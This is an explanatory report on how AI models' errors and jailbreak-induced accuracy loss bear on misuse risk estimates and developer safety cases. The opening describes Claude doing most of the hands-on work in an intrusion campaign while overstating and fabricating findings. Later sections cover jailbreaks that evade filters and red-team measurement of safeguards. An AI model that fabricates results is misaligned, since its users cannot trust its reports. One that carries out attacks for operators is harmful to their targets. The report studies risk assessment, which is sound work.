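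Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes fabricated data. For instance, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims before acting on them. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operators still broke into a small number of their targets, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The errors slowed the operators down and kept people involved, but didn't stop the campaign. Such mistakes, like faulty code, are usually quick to find because a false password fails as soon as someone tries it.

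Anthropic did not report how many false claims Claude made or how long the attackers spent checking them, so it is unknown how much of an obstacle they were. It is also impossible to tell how many more organisations the group would have broken into with an accurate model, since some targets may have had good defences. The main evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The company had a commercial reason to play down Claude's mistakes, but also a reason to emphasise them, to reassure people that Claude could not yet carry out such attacks alone.

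Fabrication may no longer slow attackers this much, because newer models do much better in controlled hacking tests, and a stronger model that tests its own results could relieve the operators of some of the checking. A later misuse report from Anthropic, published in September 2026, covers eight months of activity. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that some of its examples resemble earlier disclosures, including cases involving actors suspected of links to the Chinese and Iranian governments. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release, told the newspaper that it contained "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models.

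Those cases are important evidence about who is trying to misuse AI. They are weaker evidence about accuracy, because when a company blocks an attempt, no one finds out whether the next answers would have worked. The earlier a company stops misuse, the less evidence it has of how the attempt would have ended.

### What the records leave out

A person who tries a poison recipe and gets a harmless liquid is unlikely to tell anyone. If the recipe works, the police may investigate and find the conversation with the AI. Wrong answers therefore probably cause many more failures than are publicly recorded. Successes can also go unrecorded if an attacker uses an open-weight model or deletes the evidence.

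The people companies detect may also be the least skilled. A beginner is more likely to ask openly, while someone with more skill may disguise the request or split it into harmless-looking pieces. The invented numbers below show how this can distort the records. They describe 1,000 people who ask for dangerous help, some of whom get a usable answer.

| Group | People | With a usable answer | Detected | Detected, with a usable answer |
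|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners who ask openly | 900 | 90 | 450 | 45 |
| Skilled users who disguise the request | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 460 | 50 |

In this example, 14% of all people got a usable answer, compared with 11% of those the company detected. The records are much more misleading about who poses the danger, because skilled users account for 36% of the people with a usable answer but only 10% of those in the company's records.

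Publication can then bias the figures in the opposite direction. Suppose the company or a newspaper describes 20 of the detected cases, including 15 with usable answers because those are the most alarming. A reader would see a rate of 75%. Neither the records nor the published cases give the true rate, and nobody can correct them without knowing how many people the company missed and how the published cases were chosen.

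The GAO's tests provide rare evidence of how much companies notice, because the investigators knew exactly what they had done. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended, which shows that a determined user can finish a plan before losing access. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO could not determine whether these removals were safety measures or errors. Four tests are too few to estimate a detection rate, and companies may have noticed more than the investigators could see.

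It also shows that misuse records can include people who never intended harm. The suspended account belonged to a government investigator, and without further enquiry the company would have had no obvious way to tell it from a would-be attacker's. The Wall Street Journal's sources had the same difficulty with similar questions that people had asked Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Antena 3, it was unclear whether those users wanted a weapon or were only testing the chatbots.

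The volume of use makes it hard to study how accurate the answers are in cases of real misuse. ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion requests a day. A filter that wrongly flagged one in a million harmless requests would produce about 2,500 false alarms a day, and staff would have to separate those from the rare genuine cases before assessing the answers.

Public incident databases have the same gaps and can add errors. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) is an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated summary describes the chatbots as giving "detailed and accurate instructions" but omits that the experts had found only some answers accurate. Counting such entries also means counting news coverage, and one investigation can produce dozens of articles.

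AI companies have considerable freedom to decide which cases of misuse they report. OpenAI suspended the accounts in the Wall Street Journal's report but did not notify the authorities, and US federal law did not require it to. The company says it contacts them when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. According to Digi.no, a bill introduced by Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran in May 2026 would require AI companies to report evidence of dangerous threats. Such a law would give investigators a more complete list of attempts, but they would still need specialists to examine the answers, including those that produced no result.

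## How errors add up over a task with many steps

Records of misuse seldom show how an attempt would have ended, so estimating how often a wrong answer would have made an attempt fail requires calculation. One wrong step can ruin a whole recipe, so the share of steps a model gets right is a poor guide to the share of attempts that succeed.

### When every step has to be right

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which have to be right, and each step goes wrong with probability e regardless of what happened in the others. The first step is right with probability 1 − e, the first two are both right with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and so on:

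chance of success = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 10% per step, a ten-step task succeeds 35% of the time. With an error rate of 18%, it succeeds 14% of the time. Reducing accuracy per step from 90% to 82% therefore reduces the number of successes by 61%. That drop in accuracy is a jailbreak tax of about 9%, close to the average loss that Zhu and colleagues measured for their strongest Claude configuration.

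Over 30 steps, the same loss of accuracy would remove 94% of the successes, but few attempts would have succeeded even without it. The success rate falls from 4.2% to 0.3%, or about four fewer successes per 100 attempts, compared with 21 fewer for the ten-step task.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a short proof that the success rate on a task with n steps and an error rate of e per step can't exceed exp(−ne), where ne is the average number of errors per attempt. When e is small, the success rate almost equals this limit, so the chance of success is about 50% when attempts average 0.69 errors. That happens at about 69 steps with a 1% error rate and about 34 steps with a 2% error rate.

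The best-known use of this multiplication is in economics. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production as a series of tasks in which any mistake can destroy most of the product's value. The theory is named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Kremer used it to explain how small differences in workers' skill could produce very large differences in output and wages between countries. The multiplication is older, and he acknowledged earlier work that applied the study of reliability to organisations.

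Kremer also assumed that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one. That is less obviously true of a language model, which can answer the same question a hundred times.

The error rate and the number of steps must be based on the same division of the task. Splitting each of the ten steps in two gives 20 steps, but the error rate per step falls from 10% to about 5%, so the chance of success is still 35%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) criticises a popular argument that applies the formula to every token (word or piece of a word) a model writes and concludes that long answers are bound to go wrong. The paper cites studies in which only about 5 to 10% of tokens depended on distant context, while the rest became more predictable as the text went on. If most of the risk lies in a few decisions, a long answer may be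 hardly more likely to fail than a short one.

### Errors that somebody repairs

Let c be the share of errors that somebody notices and repairs before they do any damage. The error rate that remains is e(1 − c), so:

chance of success = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

The table applies this to the same ten-step task.

| Share of errors repaired (c) | Success with 10% errors per step | Success with 18% errors per step | Successes lost |
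|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 14% | 61% |
| 50% | 60% | 39% | 35% |
| 80% | 82% | 69% | 15% |
| 95% | 95% | 91% | 4% |

Two people can therefore agree on how much a jailbreak reduces a model's accuracy and still disagree about whether the reduction matters, because one assumes a user who repairs almost none of the errors and the other assumes a user who repairs almost all of them. The same model can have a high c with an experienced baker and a low c with a beginner.

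People must repair errors as well as notice them, so if they notice 90% of errors but can repair only half of those, c is 0.45. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together on harmless tasks. In 72% of the runs, information in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that information. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the faulty information.

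These figures can't be used to estimate c, because the sample leaves out every run in which the agents repaired their errors and succeeded. Another limitation is that a language model did the annotation. The study does show that evidence of a mistake can go unused for most of a task, since the typical error entered about a fifth of the way through.

The formula also leaves out the chance that a user replaces a correct step with a wrong one, as novices in the computer trial may have done. If f is the share of correct steps that the user spoils, the chance that a step ends up right is (1 − e)(1 − f) + ec. If 10% of steps start out wrong and the user repairs 80% of those but spoils 5% of the correct ones, the ten-step task succeeds 51% of the time, compared with 82% if the user spoils none.

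A jailbreak could change c as well as e. Suppose the errors it adds are harder to notice, as deliberately false answers might be, so that c falls from 0.8 to 0.7 while the error rate rises from 10% to 18%. Success then falls from 82% to 57%, a relative loss of 30%, which is twice what it would be if c had stayed at 0.8.

### Errors with a common cause

Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer can reduce errors, but only if the answers aren't always wrong together. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of three independent answers is wrong 10.4% of the time (0.8% for all three being wrong plus 9.6% for exactly two). But if a single misunderstanding causes all the errors, the three answers are either all right or all wrong, and the error rate stays at 20%.

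Different language models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. With independent errors, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%. Kohli calculated how many independent voters the panel was worth:

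effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here n is the number of models and γ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/γ, or about 2.6. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the same formula and proves a stronger limit. If a shared cause makes most voters wrong on certain questions, adding more voters will never correct those answers.

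Choosing more varied models gives limited protection against shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten model judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors remained even when the judges differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

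Voting among models can be less accurate than relying on the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

All of these results come from harmless questions, and most come from comparing different models. Repeated answers from one model probably have more errors in common than answers from different models do. If the model is falsifying its answers on purpose, they could all contain the same falsehood.

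For a given error rate per step, a task is more likely to succeed if the errors in its steps share a cause than if they are independent. If a model misreads a ten-step task one time in ten and gets every step wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes, each step has an error rate of 10% and the task succeeds 90% of the time. With independent errors at the same rate, it would succeed 35% of the time. If every attempt instead contains exactly one error, which is equally likely to be in any of the ten steps, each step still has an error rate of 10%, but the task never succeeds. An error rate of 10% per step is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to 90%.

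### Retries, partial success and steps that tolerate error

If someone can repeat the whole task and recognise a success, their chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the chance of success in one attempt. Three attempts raise the success rate of the ten-step task from 35% to 72% at the lower error rate, and from 14% to 36% at the higher one. With three attempts, the loss of accuracy removes about half the successes, compared with 61% for a single attempt.

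Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has run many of its tests several times with the same model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of these sets. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore more likely to fail it again than its average success rate suggests. Retries also take time and use up materials, which the formula ignores.

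When steps can partly succeed, multiplying their scores gives the average value of the final result, which may differ from the chance that the result is perfect. Kremer defined a worker's quality as the average share of the product's value that survives the worker's task. A quality of 90% could describe a baker who ruins one loaf in ten, or one who always makes the loaf 10% worse. After ten such tasks, the average value is about 35% in both cases. In the first case, about a third of the loaves are perfect and the rest are worthless, while in the second every loaf keeps about 35% of its value. If only a perfect result does harm, the two cases carry very different risks.

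Some steps also tolerate error. A baker who adds slightly too much flour still gets bread, but one who kills the yeast doesn't. If only four of the ten steps can ruin the result, n in the formula is 4. Raising the error rate from 10% to 18% then lowers the chance of success from 66% to 45%, a relative loss of 31% instead of 61%. Collins's *O-ring and foolproof sectors* describes a similar change to Kremer's theory by Garett Jones, who adds a "foolproof" sector to the economy alongside the O-ring one.

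### How success falls as tasks get longer

METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it, and estimates the length at which each model succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time. This is the O-ring formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

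Under this constant-hazard model, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The model predicts 19 minutes for the 80% success rate, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

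Ord has since accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that the risk of failure for AI agents probably isn't constant during a task. Hamilton (2026) had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, with an extra number for how the risk changes. A value of 1 means that the risk is constant, and lower values mean that it falls. Hamilton got values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, which he took as a sign that people correct their errors better. Ord also pointed out that two curves fit the data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 in how long a task can be for an agent to succeed 99% of the time.

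A curve of this shape can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if the risk of an error stays constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 1% per step and the other half 10%. Ten-step tasks then succeed 63% of the time on average. If every task had the same constant error rate, 20-step tasks would succeed 39% of the time (0.627 squared). The actual average is 47%, because most of the successes come from the easy half.

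Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao proves that the curve alone isn't enough to confirm it or rule it out. Repeated runs of the same task can provide more information. Zhao found no evidence in them that the risk falls during a task, and some evidence that it doesn't for five leading models in an older set of METR's data. The second finding depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data.

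In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably models carry out many simple steps in a row. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no specialist knowledge or planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But the best model in this experiment, answering without reasoning first, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

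The models' accuracy also fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones, so the errors were not independent. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. If one error ruins the task, the additional errors don't lower the success rate further. But they do lower the average accuracy per step, so using that average in the simple formula would underestimate the chance of a perfect run. The additional errors matter more to someone trying to repair the work, who has to find them all.

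In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest sum that each reasoning model could complete in one reply at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000. Both models would get full marks on most attempts at an ordinary test with 100 such steps, so the test would hardly distinguish them.

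### Which inputs researchers have measured

The error rates of 10% and 18%, the ten steps and the 80% repair rate are all invented. Researchers have measured real values for some of these, though mostly for harmless tasks.

| Input | What researchers have measured | What is still a guess for a dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step (e) | Accuracy on exam-style questions, and errors per step in sums and puzzles | The error rate for each step of a whole procedure |
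| Increase in e under a jailbreak | The jailbreak tax on harmless questions | Whether dangerous steps lose the same share of accuracy |
| Number of steps that must be right (n) | The length of artificial tasks | How many steps could ruin the result |
| Share of errors repaired (c) | How often people tried to check answers, and how often failed runs contained unused evidence of the error | The share that users would repair |
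| Dependence between errors | Agreement between models on exam questions, and between repeated runs of the same task | How far errors in different steps of a procedure have a common cause |

Measuring e is easy when every step has a known answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for a puzzle by giving models a random sample of its steps and assuming the earlier steps were correct. The error rate hardly changed as the puzzle got bigger. Real projects rarely have a known answer for each step, and their steps are rarely as alike as the puzzle's.

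The repair rate, c, has a large effect on the result. Raising it from 50% to 95% reduces the share of successes lost to the same drop in accuracy from 35% to 4%. There is very little evidence about its true value, so anyone who builds a risk model has to choose one by judgement. Researchers could estimate c safely by planting errors in a long harmless task and counting how many the users repair. Zhao suggests a similar experiment for AI agents, in which researchers would run the same task repeatedly at several lengths and insert errors to see how well the agents recover.

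## How error rates enter risk estimates and safety cases

The chance that an attempt succeeds is one term in a risk estimate. An analyst also needs to know how many people try, how many of them get past the safeguards, how much harm a successful attempt does, and how much harm people would have done without the model.

Suppose N people a year try to cause some kind of harm. A share g of them get past the safeguards and then succeed with probability s. The others fall back on whatever else they can find and succeed with probability s0. Each success does an amount of harm D. If the model didn't exist, N0 people would try and each success would do harm D0. Then:

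marginal risk = N × (g × s + (1 − g) × s0) × D − N0 × s0 × D0

If the model changes neither the number of people who try nor the harm per success, this simplifies to:

marginal risk = N × g × (s − s0) × D

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model to cause harm, 40% of them get past the safeguards, and 1% would succeed without the model. If the model's answers raise the success rate to 3% among the 400 who get past the safeguards, the model adds eight successes a year (400 × 2%). If the jailbreak makes the answers worse and only 2.5% succeed, the model adds six. The success rate falls by a sixth but the marginal risk falls by a quarter, because marginal risk includes only the model's advantage over other sources. When that advantage is small, a modest loss of accuracy can eliminate it. If fewer than 1% succeeded, the model would be preventing harm by misleading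 people who would have done better without it.

### Where errors enter the estimate

Errors affect s most directly, and a small loss of accuracy at each step can greatly reduce the chance of completing a long task. But they also affect the other terms.

A model known for wrong answers may deter some people from trying. Its errors can also waste the time of those who do try, and someone who spends three months on a faulty procedure makes fewer attempts that year. But fluent answers may encourage people who would otherwise never have started. Novices in the computer trial were often completely certain of wrong answers, and such misplaced confidence could add many attempts but few successes.

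Errors can also make it harder to get past the safeguards. A user who notices a mistake usually has to ask again, which gives filters and monitoring another chance to catch the misuse. If each request carries an independent 5% risk of an account ban, about 13% of users can make 40 requests without being banned, and about 5% can make 60.

The values of g and s have to come from the same jailbreak. If an analyst takes g from an attack that often gets past the filters and s from a different attack that leaves accuracy intact, the resulting risk estimate is for an attack that may not exist.

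Finally, errors can change how much harm each success causes. Malicious software might run but lock only some of a company's files, or it might spread to organisations that nobody meant to attack.

### Comparison with the web

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step framework for assessing how much risk open-weight models add to existing risk. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of what the model adds, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They say these six are insufficient by themselves to show that open models add risk, but stress that this doesn't make them wrong.

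Kapoor and colleagues use an example from biology to show why accuracy alone can't establish marginal risk. Open-weight models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. They cite 2024 studies from RAND and OpenAI, neither of which found that models gave people significantly better access to such information than the internet did. Both tested models that are now very old.

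The web is a sensible comparison because most people would use it instead, and it has errors of its own. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) notes that public biological data can contain mistakes and gaps, and that published methods may leave out details or be scattered across several papers. An analyst who compares a model's flawed answer with a perfect textbook will understate what the model adds. Since people can use both the model and the web, s should be the success rate with the two together.

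In one of the two cases they analysed in detail, sexual images of real people made without their consent, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models already added considerable risk. Factual errors do not reduce this risk, because the images do harm even though they are deliberately false.

The choice of baseline can also hide risk. Someone who can't jailbreak a leading closed model may now turn to an open-weight model with its safety training removed. If the analyst includes that model in the baseline, the closed model's marginal risk shrinks, perhaps to almost nothing. Every developer could then show that its own model adds little to what the others already offer, while the total risk keeps growing. A comparison with the web alone avoids this problem, but it doesn't describe what a person would do if one model disappeared.

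### Published risk models

Three published attempts to put numbers on misuse risk treat errors in different ways.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), a study from the research organisation SaferAI, estimates the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. Each estimate multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The researchers assume that an attacker has to complete every step of an attack, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, so they calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step.

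Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The estimate therefore reflects a model's ordinary mistakes through the tasks it fails and the success rate at each step. But Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous abilities, either by bypassing the safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model, which in the terms above means that g is 1 and the jailbreak tax is zero.

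With the best AI of October 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because AI tools might mislead the attackers or slow them down. This looks like a rare estimate in which AI's errors outweigh its help, but it came from simulated experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different specialists, supplied the estimates for all nine scenarios. Nine human experts also worked on one scenario, but it was not one of the two where risk fell.

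The simulated experts also caused part of the fall by giving narrower ranges than the ones in the baseline. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, the researchers used a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

In an invented example, a baseline damage estimate runs from 1 to 100, with 10 as the most likely value and an average of 23.5. An expert then says that AI raises the most likely value to 12, but gives a range of only 8 to 16, so the average drops to 12. The estimated damage falls by about half even though the expert thought AI would increase it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

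Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, estimated the risk that a lone attacker or a group of up to five people causes an epidemic. He used six parameters: the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths. He then asked what would happen if AI reached two thresholds. The first is met if, in a trial, a model enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work. The second is met if an expert panel judges that the model helps people write satisfactory attack plans.

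Once both thresholds are passed, without further safeguards, the estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower estimates of the yearly chance, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

The 10% already includes the effect of the model's errors, because people in such a trial would receive some wrong answers and the result would count the attempts those answers ruined. It does not include accuracy lost to a jailbreak unless the participants use a jailbroken model. An analyst could allow for that loss by entering a gain of, say, 8 points instead of 10, but would have to guess the size of the reduction. For comparison, the upper end of the 95% interval in the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models was a gain of 6.9 points, though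 the group and task were somewhat different.

The uncertainty in Righetti's estimate is far larger than the effect of any plausible jailbreak tax. His 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.15% to about 13%, a more than 80-fold difference. Even if jailbreak errors prevented 60% of successes, the estimate would fall only by a factor of 2.5.

The third attempt is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. In it, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained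 several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

Each expert had to judge privately how often a model with such scores would still mislead someone in a laboratory, so the 1.5% estimate depends on assumptions about errors that it doesn't show. Since then, OpenAI's models have outscored every individual expert on the Virology Capabilities Test. This suggests that the survey's condition is no longer remote, although outscoring individuals isn't the same as outscoring a team.

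A follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, used success in the laboratory as its measure, which reflects errors better than a test score does. Forecasters said that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that models made people five times as successful, they would expect the likelihood of an outbreak to double. So they expected much of the improvement in the laboratory not to lead to harm. If a jailbreak reduced the fivefold gain to fourfold, and risk rose linearly with the gain, the likelihood would be 1.75 times its original level instead of 2. This is only a rough guide, because a single answer can't show whether the relationship is linear.

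| Risk model | The model's ordinary mistakes | Accuracy lost to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Partly explicit, through benchmark tasks and the success rate at each step | Absent, because attackers have complete access |
| Righetti | Hidden in the result of a trial with people | Absent, unless the trial uses a jailbroken model |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Hidden in each forecaster's judgement of what test scores mean | No separate figure |

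### How a safety case could claim credit for errors

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a safety case for a hypothetical company that relies on its safeguards to keep the risk acceptably low. It concerns novices, whom they define as individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They estimate the risk as:

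risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average depends on how long different people are willing to keep going, since the chance of success grows with the time they invest. The developer makes this estimate for a world without the model and again for one with the safeguarded model, then subtracts. (The paper's formula for the world without the model contains the success curve of the unsafeguarded model, apparently by mistake.)

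Safeguards lower the risk in this calculation only by delaying people. Suppose a novice with the unsafeguarded model would make 60 useful requests in 30 days. If getting those requests past the safeguards adds 20 days, the novice will have the same chance of success on day 50 as they would otherwise have had on day 30, and some people will have given up by then.

To measure the extra time, the developer pays skilled testers, known as a red team, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unsafeguarded model's answer, and the tester moves on when the score is high enough. If a jailbreak spoils the answer, the tester has to try again and the additional time counts as protection, so lost accuracy can raise the measured protection even though the formula has no term for accuracy. A grader that rejects correct answers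 would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

The testers also learn their score after each submission, which a real attacker would not. In an appendix, Clymer and colleagues compare three ways of handling this:

- The testers don't know the right answer and lose a lot of time for each wrong one they submit, as an attacker would after acting on it.
- The testers don't know the right answer but can submit without a penalty, up to once every five minutes.
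- The testers know the right answer from the start, so they can see exactly where the model has gone wrong.

The penalty is the most realistic choice and gives the most credit for errors. Clymer and colleagues use the version without a penalty in their main case because it is more likely to overstate risk than understate it. They also point out that the penalty is difficult to use in practice, because testers who see the same requests repeatedly will learn the answers, and may be able to look them up if the developer uses harmless substitutes.

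The size of the penalty would be hard to justify. Suppose it takes two hours to get an answer past the safeguards, 20% of jailbroken answers contain a mistake the attacker doesn't notice, and each such mistake sets the attacker back ten days. Errors then add an average of two days per answer, much more than the jailbreak itself. But the unsafeguarded model makes mistakes too, and its success curve already includes the resulting delays. If 15% of its answers contain an unnoticed mistake, the jailbreak accounts for only the other five percentage points, or half a day per answer. A developer that claimed the full two days would be counting three quarters of the protection twice. Both estimates also depend on the ten-day figure, which is a guess.

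Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards, in which someone releases a jailbreak that works on every request. They assume that the jailbroken model performs as well as it would without safeguards. In their illustration, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer that responds within one month has enough time. If the jailbreak also made the answers worse, the developer would have longer, but the safety case doesn't depend on this.

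### What developers assume

According to Murray and colleagues, AI companies' safety frameworks typically set thresholds for dangerous abilities and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses one, without estimating the risk itself. Such a framework has no obvious way to account for a jailbreak tax, because its thresholds concern what a model can do before anyone tries to bypass the safeguards.

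Recent tests follow the same logic. OpenAI switched off its filters for SecureBio's evaluations, and most participants in Anthropic's trials with Mythos 5 used a version without safeguards. Neither company appears to have lowered its results to account for accuracy lost to a jailbreak. But Anthropic did take the model's ordinary errors into account when it judged Mythos 5 to be below its weapons threshold.

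That kind of reasoning becomes less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic as saying it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. Under such a standard, a model's errors support a developer's safety case only if the developer can show that they will stop nearly everyone who attempts misuse, and a test score can't show that. Epoch AI also found that models quickly reach top scores on the biology tests that developers report most often, and that what those scores mean for risk is uncertain.

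### Should a safety case rely on errors?

The argument that errors limit misuse risk rests partly on Nikolić and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks can reduce accuracy by as much as 92%. It also depends on risk estimates subtracting what an attacker could do without the model. If even unsafeguarded models have given novices little clear advantage in laboratory work, jailbroken models may give them almost none. Many reported jailbreaks would then overstate the danger, because their success rates count answers no more useful to an attacker than a web search. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) adds that the research behind claims of biological risk was at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. But weak evidence of danger doesn't establish safety, and that review predates the strongest results on biology tests.

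Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to lower their estimate of a jailbroken model's uplift to account for lost accuracy unless someone has tested that specific combination of model, jailbreak and task. A developer that had measured such a loss could therefore still count it in its risk assessment.

The best argument for their advice is that attackers can choose which jailbreak to use. A high average loss of accuracy is little protection if one jailbreak gets through and leaves the model's abilities intact, and others can copy that jailbreak once somebody shares it. Zhu and colleagues report an attack that evades Anthropic's filters and lowers the accuracy of their strongest Claude configuration by only about 2%. In their tests, versions of the attack that were better at evading the filter did not make the answers worse, so stronger filters may not force attackers to accept worse answers.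 A loss that a developer measures before release can also disappear when someone finds a better jailbreak, but the safety case has to hold for as long as the model is in use.

But the evidence doesn't show that the loss is negligible. Zhu and colleagues measured the 2% loss on single multiple-choice questions. If a model without safeguards gets 90% of steps right and loses 2% of that accuracy, it will complete a ten-step task 18% less often when nobody corrects its errors. The average loss in their long research tasks was 40%. Losses on dangerous questions could also differ from those on harmless ones.

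These gaps matter less for a safety case than for a forecast. A developer making a safety case has to show that the risk is low, so it shouldn't claim a protection of unknown size. A forecaster estimating the most likely level of harm should include a best guess of the loss, because setting it to zero would bias the estimate upwards. However, Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which overstate the risk too much can "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit.

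Rare successes are another reason not to rely on a high failure rate. Suppose 990 beginners each have a 0.1% chance of success and ten skilled people each have a 20% chance. On average, about one beginner and two skilled people succeed. Now suppose errors halve the beginners' chances but lower the skilled people's only from 20% to 19%, because skilled people repair most mistakes. Expected successes fall from about 3.0 to 2.4, a drop of only a fifth, even though errors halved the chances of 99% of the people. In Righetti's scenario, a single success could kill a great many people, so 2.4 expected successes would still be far too many.

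This argument is strongest for subjects where skilled attackers exist and can check the answers they get. It is weaker where even experts have to carry out the procedure to tell a good answer from a bad one, since an error may set them back almost as much as it would a beginner.

### When the wrong answer does the harm

A failed attempt isn't always harmless. A person who follows faulty instructions for an explosive or a poison may be injured, and so may family members, neighbours or the emergency workers who respond. These accidents need a term of their own:

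added accident harm = people who follow the answers × (accident rate with the model − accident rate with other sources) × harm per accident

The subtraction matters here too, because people also get hurt by following bad instructions from the web.

Whether errors in the information reduce harm overall depends on how much harm a success would cause compared with an accident, which varies by subject. Suppose that among 400 people who get past the safeguards, errors reduce the number of successes from 12 to 10 but raise the number of accidents from 4 to 8. If each success injures 100 people and each accident injures two, the errors prevent 200 injuries and cause eight. If each success injures only two people, the errors prevent four injuries and still cause eight. Errors are therefore most likely to be a net benefit where the intended harm is enormous, unless an accident could also cause enormous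 harm.

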